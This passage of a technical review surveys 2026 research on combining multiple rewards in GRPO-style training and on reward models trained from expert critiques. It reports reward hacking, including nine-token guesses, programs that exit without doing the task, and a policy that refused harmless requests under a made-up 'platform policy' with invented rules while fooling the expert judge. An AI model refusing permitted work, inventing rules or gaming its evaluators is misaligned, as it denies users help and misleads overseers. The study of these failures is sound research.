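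GDPO then normalizes the advantages across the whole training batch, so they do not grow as the developer adds rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to learn. The advantages in each group already average zero, so the step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number and cannot change which answers the update reinforces.

### Tool calls, maths problems and code

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the required format. They ran each method five times. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy on a standard tool-calling test when trained with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. It followed the format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains over GRPO were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

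They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives the totals (0,1) and (0,2) different advantages. Accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never learned the format. One likely reason is that the correctness score has a much wider range than the format score. When every answer in a group contains an equally bad call, dividing by the standard deviation turns a small difference in format into a full-sized advantage. Without the division, the advantage stays small.

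The maths experiments rewarded answers for being correct and for being at most 4,000 tokens long. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
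| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods made the answers far shorter but reduced accuracy on AIME, GDPO by less than GRPO. With the smallest model, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on all four of the other maths tests, but results were mixed with the two larger models. GDPO left fewer answers over the length limit in all 15 comparisons. Liu and colleagues did not train a model on correctness alone, so the length reward's effect on accuracy is unknown.

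During training of the smallest model, GRPO and GDPO both earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO, whose correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, putting the GDPO model above the untrained model. More answers exceeded the limit (29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO), as expected if hard problems need long solutions.

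The coding experiments used this conditional length reward from the start. With two rewards, GDPO's programs passed more tests than GRPO's on all four test sets, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO had fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs. These results show that separate normalization can improve on a sum that already gives correctness priority, but not that it could replace that priority.

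Other developers soon adopted GDPO. For example, *APE* (2026) used it to train models that rewrite prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) used it to train agents that search for information.

### Why the easier reward wins

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a much less favourable analysis, which covers any rule that treats two rewards alike. Their mathematical model has a main reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity. The policy can choose among three behaviours:

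- The useless behaviour earns nothing.
- The shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward, and also earns the main one with probability $\eta$.
- The honest attempt earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns the main reward alone with probability $\rho$, or nothing.

A rule $f$ combines the two rewards. Its value must stay the same when the rewards are swapped, never fall when an output receives an additional reward, and be higher for one reward than for none. By the theorem, if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, the average GRPO update eventually raises the probability of the shortcut to 1 from any starting policy.

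The proof compares the two behaviours case by case. With probability $\eta$, both earn both rewards. In the remaining cases the shortcut always earns one reward, while the honest attempt does so only with probability $\rho$, and the rule values either reward equally. The difference in average value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{shortcut}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{honest}] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big],$$

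which is always positive. An output's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises and the others stay the same, so the shortcut also has the higher average advantage. The useless behaviour dies out, and the shortcut then displaces the honest attempt.

For example, let $\eta$ be 0.1 and $\rho$ be 0.9. The honest attempt is correct 91% of the time and the shortcut 10% of the time, but under a plain sum the shortcut has the higher average total, 1.10 compared with 1.01. In a calculation that began with 45% honest attempts and 5% shortcuts, the honest attempts became more common at first, and the shortcut took over only after thousands of updates, so a developer who stopped early would not have seen the problem.

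When the rewards are simply added, training unsurprisingly finds the behaviour with the higher total. The theorem also shows that a good starting point does not help and that other even-handed rules have the same fault. But the theorem's model leaves out a fourth behaviour, learning to solve problems in fewer words. If a language model can learn to be correct and brief often enough, that behaviour gets more reward than the shortcut. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that adding a brevity reward to a correctness reward must fail, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

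### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues' remedy, trust-anchored gating, gives one reward priority. If $R_P$ is that reward, called the anchor, and $R_A$ the auxiliary one, the policy trains on

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. In the three-behaviour model, this reward makes the honest attempt win from any starting point if it sometimes succeeds. Liu and colleagues used the same reward, apart from a factor of 2 that GRPO's normalization removes, when they applied the length reward only to correct answers.

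A developer who knows that correctness matters most can simply make it the anchor. Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose without being told. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far it has moved from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[\log \pi_k(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[\text{length of } y\big]}.$$

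Here $\pi_k$ is the copy of the model trained on reward $k$. The reward whose copy changed least becomes the anchor. The idea is that a reward that can be gamed pushes the model toward outputs it almost never produced before, such as a bare guess.

This procedure picked correctness in every test. The copy trained on the auxiliary reward had moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as the copy trained on correctness. It was important to measure this distance on the trained copy's outputs, because the original model's outputs almost never include the new trick. When the researchers used the original model's outputs instead, the procedure would have picked brevity for Qwen3-4B.

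The procedure could still pick a poor anchor, because a reward that moves the model little is not necessarily important. If the original model is nearly always polite, for instance, training on politeness will hardly move it, so politeness would become the anchor. Correctness rewards can also be exploited, for example by code written to fool a weak set of tests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low movement does not guarantee agreement with what the developer wants.

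### Short wrong answers and fast wrong programs

The main experiments trained two Qwen3 models on hard maths problems for 500 steps, with answers cut off at 512 tokens. The brevity reward went to answers under 200 tokens. A second auxiliary reward went to any answer that ended in a negative number. This reward was deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 1,498 new problems. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

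| Training reward | Pass@4, with brevity | Average tokens | Correct and short | Pass@4, with negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 0.634 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% | 0.041 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% | 0.051 |
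| Each normalized, then added (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 0.632 |

The untrained model probably scored low because of the cutoff, since its answers averaged 497 tokens. Adding the brevity reward to the correctness reward taught the model to write a nine-token guess, which was right about a fifth of the time. Training with the gate produced answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone, but pass@4 was about five points lower.

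Taking the lower of the two rewards also failed, although it gives no reward for a short wrong answer. It gives none for a long correct answer either, so a lucky guess was the easiest way for the model to get any reward. The gate gives half the reward for a long correct answer, so the model is still rewarded for solving problems while it learns to shorten its solutions.

The gate did not confine brevity to correct answers. With the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, about 7% of answers were short and wrong after training on correctness alone, compared with 39% after training with the gate, even though short wrong answers received no reward. The model seems to have learned to write less on problems it could solve, and to have carried that habit over to problems it could not.

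Rewarding programs for speed had similar effects. A program earned the main reward if it passed every test and the auxiliary reward if it ran in under 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.593 with correctness alone, 0.350 with the sum, 0.372 with MO-GRPO and 0.595 with the gate. The gate also raised the share of programs that were both correct and faster than a human-written solution from 16.4% to 21.5%, though Qwen3-1.7B did not show this gain. When the researchers lowered the limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, 91% of the programs written after training on the sum exited immediately without doing the task. The coding test had only 185 problems, so small differences are weak evidence.

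### When a smaller weight was enough

The table contains one clear success for ordinary weighting. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B resisted the negative-answer reward almost as well as it did with the gate. The same weights failed with Qwen3-1.7B, where pass@4 fell to 0.040. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 with that model, and in every case it ended up giving negative answers almost all the time, though smaller weights delayed this.

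GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain why. Suppose none of a model's eight answers to a hard problem is correct, and one is negative. With an auxiliary weight of 0.1, that answer gets a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0, so its advantage is 2.47. A weight of 1 would give it the same advantage. Making the weight small therefore doesn't reduce the auxiliary reward's influence on problems the model can't solve, where the temptation is greatest. In the three-behaviour model, removing the division restores the effect of the weight, and the honest attempt wins if the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the main one is below $\rho$. The researchers tested this version of GRPO only with equal weights, so the simplest alternative to a gate, which is to combine this version with a small auxiliary weight, remains untried.

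Other exceptions involved different models, which had learned behaviour that the theorem leaves out. Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason within a 128-token limit, and the plain sum left its accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, not far below the gate's 0.627. Training on correctness alone reached 0.766, so every method that shortened the answers also lowered accuracy. The sum was also less harmful for the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had a 512-token limit. Its accuracy was 0.579 with the sum, compared with 0.663 with the gate and 0.708 with correctness alone.

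Even the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 0.044 with the negative-answer reward, after matching the accuracy from training on correctness alone for most of the run. With the gate, accuracy was 0.711.

### Weights that follow the lagging reward

Yuan and colleagues introduced Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP) in September 2026. It uses the separate scores to change the weights during training. In one of their maths runs, the model could earn up to one point each for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. This was the total's fastest rise, so anyone watching only the total would have missed the drop in accuracy.

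The researchers describe how such a collapse sustains itself. A wrong answer that is short and well formatted scores 2 out of 3, so such answers become more common. Soon most groups contain no correct answer, and GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group, has nothing to reinforce.

AMRP tracks each reward's recent average $\mu_k$, its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and its latest change $\Delta_k$. With the default settings, it computes

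$$U_k = s\big(5(\bar\mu - \mu_k)\big)\,\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}\Big)\,s\big(-5\Delta_k\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{K\,U_k}{\sum_j U_j},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the $K$ averages and $s(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$ is a smooth function that stays positive and rises with $z$. The three factors are large for a reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot, or has stopped improving. If we take the averages from step 40, treat every reward as 0 or 1 and assume no recent change, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.9 and the other two less than 0.1 each. At that point the model would be training almost entirely on accuracy.

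With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy on three maths tests was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights and 60.7% with AMRP. Fixed weights that counted accuracy twice as much as format or length reached only 45.9%. AMRP did worse than equal weights on the easier rewards, scoring about 70% on both format and length compared with about 94%, so the plain average of all three criteria was higher with equal weights. That average is a poor guide here because a wrong answer is not useful even if it is short and well formatted.

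Other tasks gave different results. When models had to answer questions with citations, AMRP raised correctness and citation quality together. In open-ended chat, the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence already rose together, and the average score improved by only about half a point. The reward model that trained those chat models also scored them.

The algorithm mattered too. With equal weights, Proximal Policy Optimization, which compares outputs with a learned baseline instead of with one another, kept accuracy at 54.3%. Comparing outputs within groups, as GRPO does, therefore seems to have made the collapse in this experiment much worse.

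AMRP gives more weight to a lagging reward, which is justified only if the reward matters and the model can earn it without gaming it. In Li and colleagues' brevity experiment, the untrained Qwen3-4B earned the brevity reward 1.1% of the time and the correctness reward 4.9% of the time, so AMRP would probably have begun by raising the weight on brevity. Neither paper tested this.

### A minimum for one reward

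Some earlier methods also kept rewards separate and adjusted the balance between them. Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, separates people's preferences about helpfulness from those about harmlessness and changes the balance during training. Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to limit over-optimization. With a constraint, the developer sets a required level for one reward, and the algorithm raises that reward's weight when the policy falls below the level and lowers the weight when the policy exceeds it.

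Li and colleagues adapted Moskovitz and colleagues' method to their brevity test. The policy trained on $R_P + \nu R_A$, and after each batch the weight changed to

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \nu + 0.05\,(0.5 - \text{share of short answers})\big).$$

The weight started at 0.5, and the constraint required at least half the answers to be short. Once nearly all were short, the weight fell by 0.025 per batch and reached zero in about 20 steps. From then on, the model trained on correctness alone, but it still ended with nine-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.222.

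Removing the brevity reward did not undo the damage. When all eight answers in a group are nine-token guesses, there is no worked solution to earn a positive advantage, so the model keeps choosing among guesses. The constraint also set a minimum for brevity but none for correctness. A minimum for correctness would have been a fairer test of the approach. With the Llama models, the same constrained training kept accuracy above 0.6 under the brevity reward, about as high as the gate did.

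### Why separate normalization helped in one study and failed in another

GDPO improved on GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but MO-GRPO collapsed in experiments by Li and colleagues. The two methods normalize rewards in the same way, and GDPO's additional step rescales a whole batch at once, which leaves the relative advantages unchanged. The different results therefore probably do not come from the algorithms, and the rewards are a more likely explanation.

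Separate normalization favours whichever reward is rarer in a group. Suppose a model gives eight answers, of which six are long and correct, one is long and wrong, and one is a short, wrong guess.

| Answer | Correct | Short | GRPO on the sum | Each normalized, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six long, correct | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| One long, wrong | 0 | 0 | −2.47 | −1.97 |
| One short, wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

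The summed reward is the same for the guess and the correct answers. Normalizing each reward separately gives the guess more than four times the advantage of the correct answers, because it is the only short answer in the group. Once most answers are short guesses, separate normalization also keeps them common. If a group has one long correct answer and seven short guesses, one of which is correct, the long answer gets 1.62 for being correct and −2.47 for being long, so training makes it less likely.

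This can happen only if correct answers are usually long. Liu and colleagues' limit of 4,000 tokens left room for a worked solution to most problems, so a correct answer could earn both rewards. Once nearly every answer was within the limit, all the answers in a group got the same length reward, which normalized to zero, so the update depended on correctness. With Li and colleagues' limit of 200 tokens, only 11.8% of Qwen3-4B's answers were both correct and short enough after training on correctness alone.

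Li and colleagues' calculations for MO-GRPO, which their theorem does not cover, support the same conclusion. With groups of eight and $\rho = 0.9$, a policy of honest attempts is unstable if $\eta$ is below 0.18, so even a few shortcuts eventually take over. Above that value, the outcome depends on the starting point. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.8 raises the threshold to 0.49. When the main task is harder, separate normalization is safe only if a single answer can satisfy both rewards more often.

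Yuan and colleagues' results with GDPO fall in between. The model's answers could be up to 3,000 tokens long. Average accuracy was 55.9% before training and fell to 37.5% with GRPO, but only to 52.5% with GDPO and equal weights, so separate normalization prevented most of the loss. Adding AMRP's weights to GDPO raised accuracy to 57.2%.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a less formal report, describes another way separate normalization can fail. None of its four attempts to normalize five rewards separately for a search agent did better than a single reward that credited good search behaviour only when the answer was correct. Verma attributes this to how closely the rewards are related. A thorough search tends to be better supported but also to use more resources, so gains on one reward come with losses on another. However, one run crashed and another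 ran out of memory, so the method may not be responsible for every failure.

An easy auxiliary reward can help when the main reward is incomplete. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators on a reward for including the requested objects, and the models began to leave out backgrounds. Adding a reward for human preference, with its own value estimate, made the images richer and delayed the shortcuts, although they still appeared in long runs. A gate on the object reward would not have prevented this by itself, because the images without backgrounds did contain the requested objects.

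## Expert critiques used to train a reward model

An expert judge has time to read only a small fraction of the short stories a model writes during training, so developers can train a reward model to imitate the expert. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether a reward model is harder to exploit if it learns from the expert's written reasoning rather than from scores alone. The model trained on reasoning was much harder to exploit, but unlike the score-only model, it could also reason before giving a score.

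### Training, fresh feedback and updating

A strong AI model took the place of the human expert. In the main task, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a detailed critique of each story, considered what score it deserved, and scored it from 0 to 100. The reward model was another copy of Qwen3-8B. In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research, Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert, and another copy of Haiku was the reward model.

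The most successful method repeated four steps:

1. The policy writes outputs, and the expert evaluates them.
2. The researchers fine-tune the reward model to reproduce the expert's evaluations, including the critique and the score.
3. The policy trains against the reward model for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert evaluates new outputs from the changed policy, and the process returns to step 2.

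The fresh feedback in step 4 matters because a reward model that scores the policy's early stories accurately can misjudge its later ones. Ye and Benton checked this by training new policies from scratch with the reward models saved after each round. The reward models from the second and third rounds could produce the full improvement, but the first, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, could not.

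The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{start}}},$$

where each $S$ is an average score from the expert. $S_{\text{start}}$ is the untrained policy's score, and $S_{\text{max}}$ is the score after training directly on the expert's own scores, which took on the order of 100,000 evaluations. The gap was 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so recovering 80% of it in the story task means gaining about 31 points. The maximum is partly a matter of choice. With further training, the outputs lost their variety, and the researchers decided by hand where to stop.

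### Full evaluations compared with scores alone

The table shows the results for stories. The middle column gives the number of expert evaluations before training and in each later round.

| Reward model | Expert evaluations | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned, given the expert's instructions | none for training | 8% |
| Trained on full evaluations | 20,000 + 10,000 | 100% |
| Trained on full evaluations | 9,000 + 4,500 | about 80% |
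| Trained on full evaluations | 3,000 + 1,500 | about 80% |
| Trained with written feedback, no scores | 3,000 + 1,500 | about 80% |
| Trained on scores alone | 20,000 + 10,000 | over-optimized within 200 steps in every round |

Fresh feedback alone was not enough. The score-only model received as many evaluations as the model that recovered the whole gap. Each update brought the score-only model's scores back into line with the expert's, but the policy soon learned new ways to raise the reward while the expert's scores fell.

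To train without the expert's scores, Ye and Benton showed the reward model a story along with the expert's critique and had it write its own evaluation. They discarded any evaluation that mentioned the critique and trained the reward model to produce the rest from the story alone. This worked as well as training on the same number of full evaluations, and it used about a seventh as many evaluations as the score-only model. The scores therefore added little once the critique was available. However, a critique that calls an ending clumsy and the dialogue lifeless also indicates roughly what score the story would get, so the reward model still had information about overall quality.

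For research plans, training on full evaluations recovered the whole gap even in the smaller version, which used 3,000 initial evaluations and 1,500 per round. Ye and Benton did not train a score-only model on this task, so they compared the two methods directly only on stories. They ran each method only once or twice. The score-only model failed in every round, which makes bad luck less likely, but the rounds were part of one continuous process, so they are not independent tests.

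### Richer labels or time to reason?

The reward model trained on full evaluations writes a critique before it gives a score, so it can work through a story's strengths and faults. The score-only model outputs a score immediately, from a newly added output layer. It could have failed because its training data lacked critiques, because it couldn't reason before scoring, or because it didn't use the language model's existing ability to judge in words. A reward model that reasons before scoring but learns only from the expert's scores would be a good control.

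*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with reward models of this kind. The expert was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose reasoning researchers can read. It scored answers to general prompts from 0 to 9, and the researchers used several methods to train Qwen3 reward models to match its scores. They then trained policies against each reward model for up to 1,200 steps and had the expert score the results. Agreement is a standard measure that equals 100 when a reward model's scores match the expert's perfectly.

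| Reward model | Agreement with expert | Expert's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Score only, with rubrics by the expert, 14B | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasons first, learned from scores, 8B | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| Reasons first, learned from the expert's reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Became very high |
| Reasons first, learned from the expert's reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Became very high |

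The third and fourth reward models both reasoned before scoring and agreed with the expert almost equally often. Policies trained against the third still over-optimized, even though it was twice as large as the fourth. Reasoning before scoring was therefore not enough to prevent over-optimization, and the expert's reasoning contributed something that its scores did not, which supports Ye and Benton's interpretation of their result. The comparison with rubrics also shows that written criteria could raise a score-only model's agreement with the expert without making it safe to train against.

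The length of the reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained 8B reward models on shorter reasoning from the expert, averaging 200 tokens in a medium version and 43 in a short one, compared with 982 in the original. The short version led to the worst over-optimization, and even the medium version produced weaker policies on average than the original. A reward model seems to need both the expert's reasoning to learn from and enough tokens to make use of it.

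### High scores from a deceived expert

The very high scores in the last two rows of the table did not mean good answers. The researchers read outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4B reasoning model and found that it had learned to refuse harmless requests. A user who asked for 350 words about habits to change got a refusal citing a "platform policy" against writing text. After the refusal, the policy wrote a line announcing the end of the response, praise for the refusal, and detailed, made-up rules that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers checked more than 100 outputs and found this pattern consistently.

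The expert rated these outputs highly, and several attempts to warn it through its instructions failed. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. Policies trained from two other starting models did not do as well on the benchmark.

Learning from the expert's reasoning evidently made the reward model a closer copy of the expert, possibly including its weaknesses. A trick that works on the reward model is then likely to work on the expert too, so the expert's scores keep rising, without the drop that usually signals over-optimization.

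Ye and Benton's figures are open to the same doubt. Claude Opus 4.1 both supplied the critiques and scored the stories to measure the gap recovered, and the paper reports no ratings by people or by an unrelated model. Nothing in the paper suggests that the stories received misleadingly high scores. But recovering 100% of the gap means only that the policy's stories scored as well with Claude Opus 4.1 as those of a policy trained directly on its scores, and that second policy could itself have learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. Blind ratings by human readers would be a better test. Ye and Benton also acknowledge that a model's feedback is simpler than a real expert's preferences.

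### Critiques placed in the prompt

Written feedback helped much less when Ye and Benton put it in the reward model's prompt than when they trained on it. In one version, the strong model compared ten of the expert's evaluations with the reward model's own and wrote a grading rubric to correct the differences. They generated 20 rubrics and used the three that brought the reward model closest to the expert. For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 evaluations, most of which were used to choose rubrics and monitor over-optimization. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. For research plans, rubrics also recovered about 35%, which was no better than the 39% from a reward model that received only the expert's instructions.

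Giving the reward model five complete evaluations as examples was largely ineffective, and policies over-optimized against these prompts faster than against rubrics. Choosing examples separately for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gap, but the same approach did not help with research plans. Selecting outputs where the reward model was least consistent or disagreed most with the expert did not help either.

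To choose among prompts, the researchers used a measure that follows from how the policy gradient works. If a small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to the reward model's advantage $A_{\text{pr}}$, the expert's average score changes by about

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\, A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)\big],$$

where $R_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's score and $\eta$ the size of the step. The expert's score should therefore rise whenever the two are positively correlated among outputs for the same prompt. Higher correlation usually did predict a better policy when the prompts were of the same type. But the formula was too optimistic, and in later rounds the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. One possible reason is that some failures, such as rambling or incoherent text, appear suddenly and lower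 the score far more than a small step would suggest.

One drawback of fine-tuning is that it needs a lot of feedback. Training Qwen3-8B on a small number of full evaluations made it agree with the expert less than before, and the researchers needed several thousand to get past this drop. Someone who can collect only a few hundred critiques may do better with a rubric.

### Critiques from other sources

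In earlier work, *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2025) used critiques written by language models rather than by an expert or a stronger version of the training loop. They appended a critique to every answer before the reward model scored it. They trained on 5,000 human preferences and estimated that a good critique was about as useful as 40 additional preference pairs.

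The benefit depended on how capable the reward model already was. Critiques by GPT-4-Turbo raised the accuracy of a reward model built on LLaMA-7B from 54.5% to 75.0% on reasoning questions. With the same critiques, a reward model built on Command R, a stronger model, fell from 90.3% to 87.1% on those questions and from 63.4% to 51.3% on a second benchmark, though it improved on difficult chat questions. Critiques by a weak model lowered the LLaMA-based model's accuracy on safety questions from 60.0% to 38.8%.

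The reward model also received a critique for every answer in the test, so a good part of the improvement may come from GPT-4-Turbo's judgment, passed on through the critiques. Some baselines were also strangely poor. Without critiques, the LLaMA-based model picked the better reply in ordinary chat only 20% of the time, far below chance. Ye and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not train a policy.

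Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, removed the stronger critic. Their reward model writes its own critique, then reads it and gives a score. To create training data, the original language model wrote several critiques of each answer, each with a provisional score. The researchers kept a pair only if the answer that people preferred had the higher average score, and then had the model summarize or rank the critiques. They trained on both tasks together with the loss

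$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda(t)\,\ell_{\text{critique}} + (1-\lambda(t))\,\ell_{\text{reward}}.$$

The weight $\lambda(t)$ is 1 for most of training, while the model learns to write critiques, then falls in the last pass through the data, as the model learns to score. This suits both tasks because critique writing benefits from repeated passes, but reward prediction soon overfits.

Accuracy was 3.7% to 7.3% higher than with standard reward models and AI judges. The critiques contained no expertise beyond the human preferences used to filter them, so much of the gain probably came from reasoning before scoring. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning raised agreement with the expert but did not by itself prevent over-optimization. The filter also removed pairs on which the model disagreed with people, so cleaner data could explain part of the gain.

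In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the "language feedback" is a corrected answer with no explanation. The reward model learns to turn the rejected answer of each pair into the preferred one and to leave the preferred one unchanged. During policy training, each token earns +1 until the answer first differs from the reward model's version. After that, a token earns −1 if it differs and 0 if it matches.

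This method uses the same preferences as an ordinary reward model, so any advantage must come from how it learns from them and when it gives rewards. With a 2-billion-parameter policy, ordinary training made dialogue summaries about 10% longer, while this method made them 1% longer. In safety training, the policy refused too often when trained with the ordinary reward model, and its usefulness score fell from −3.5 to −9.6. With token-level rewards, the score fell only to −4.1, and the answers were also safer according to GPT-4.

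Zhou and colleagues also tried adding up the token rewards and giving the policy the total at the end of the answer. GPT-4 still preferred these policies to ordinary ones in 67% to 79% of comparisons, so the new training target helped even when the policy received one number. But the usefulness score was −9.2, hardly better than with the ordinary reward model. Preventing excessive refusals apparently depended on rewarding individual tokens, much as frequent rewards helped in Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment. When the researchers removed the positive rewards, the policies often avoided penalties by writing nothing.

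### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model that writes critiques can reach the same verdict as human experts for different reasons. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second of two answers, mainly because the first broke the limit and left out the game's name. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second answer, but it praised the emoji and the clear labels and never checked the length. The larger model o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons.

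Training a reward model on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse, since a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing. Wang and colleagues split experts' written reasons into separate points and found that the share a reward model reproduced fell from 25% to 21% after verdict-only training. Remarks that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of the reasons given.

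The researchers then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons, with more credit for listing the important ones first. This raised the share of the experts' points that the reward model reproduced to 37%. On creative writing judged by a different group of people, the share was 25%, compared with 24% before training and 17% after verdict-only training, so the method mostly prevented a decline there. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the reward model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

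In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) show why a reward model's reasons matter for policy training. Two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks. A policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained against RRM-32B collapsed. On one of the benchmarks, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues then trained reward models that earned a point only if both the verdict and the reasons were right.

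Across the reward models in the study, policy performance had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of answers that had both a correct verdict and correct reasons, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for verdict accuracy alone. However, the study covered only a handful of reward models, including some trained to do well on the new measure. Those models also learned from a stronger model's knowledge, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference explanations after being told which answer was better.

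A third method, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, gives partial credit. A helper model trained on human critiques lists the points that a good evaluation should cover, and another labels each point in the reward model's critique as correct, missing or wrong. If the verdict is right, the reward increases with

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e},$$

where $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of correct, missing and wrong points. A critique with three correct points, one missing and one wrong gets 6/9, or 0.67. If every attempt at a verdict fails, the reward model sees the list of points and tries again without being told which answer is better.

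The table compares policies trained against verdict-only and reason-checked reward models.

| Study | Test of the policy | Verdict only | Reasons checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 8B reward model | Average of eight benchmarks | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B reward model | Average of eight benchmarks | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |
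| Wang and colleagues | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Li and colleagues | IFEval | 83.7 | 87.1 |

In each comparison, both reward models reasoned before giving a verdict, so the chance to reason cannot explain the difference. This makes the comparisons better evidence for the value of written reasons than Ye and Benton's score-only comparison. The Arena-Hard results need some caution because Liu and colleagues' policy scored very well on that benchmark with false refusals. IFEval is harder to game because programs check whether an answer follows instructions, such as a word limit. Verdict-only training slightly lowered the policy's IFEval score, from 84.8 to 83.7, while EnGRICH raised it.

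But checking reasons does not always help. When Li and colleagues retrained earlier methods on the same base models, a method that rewarded agreement with human reasons averaged 65.9 on seven reward-model benchmarks, the same as verdict-only training, although it used only the fifth of the data that had human critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead rewards similarity to human critiques. Its method averaged 66.3 in this comparison, and EnGRICH averaged 69.2. The paper acknowledges that its similarity measure is right only about 86% of the time, which can make training unstable.

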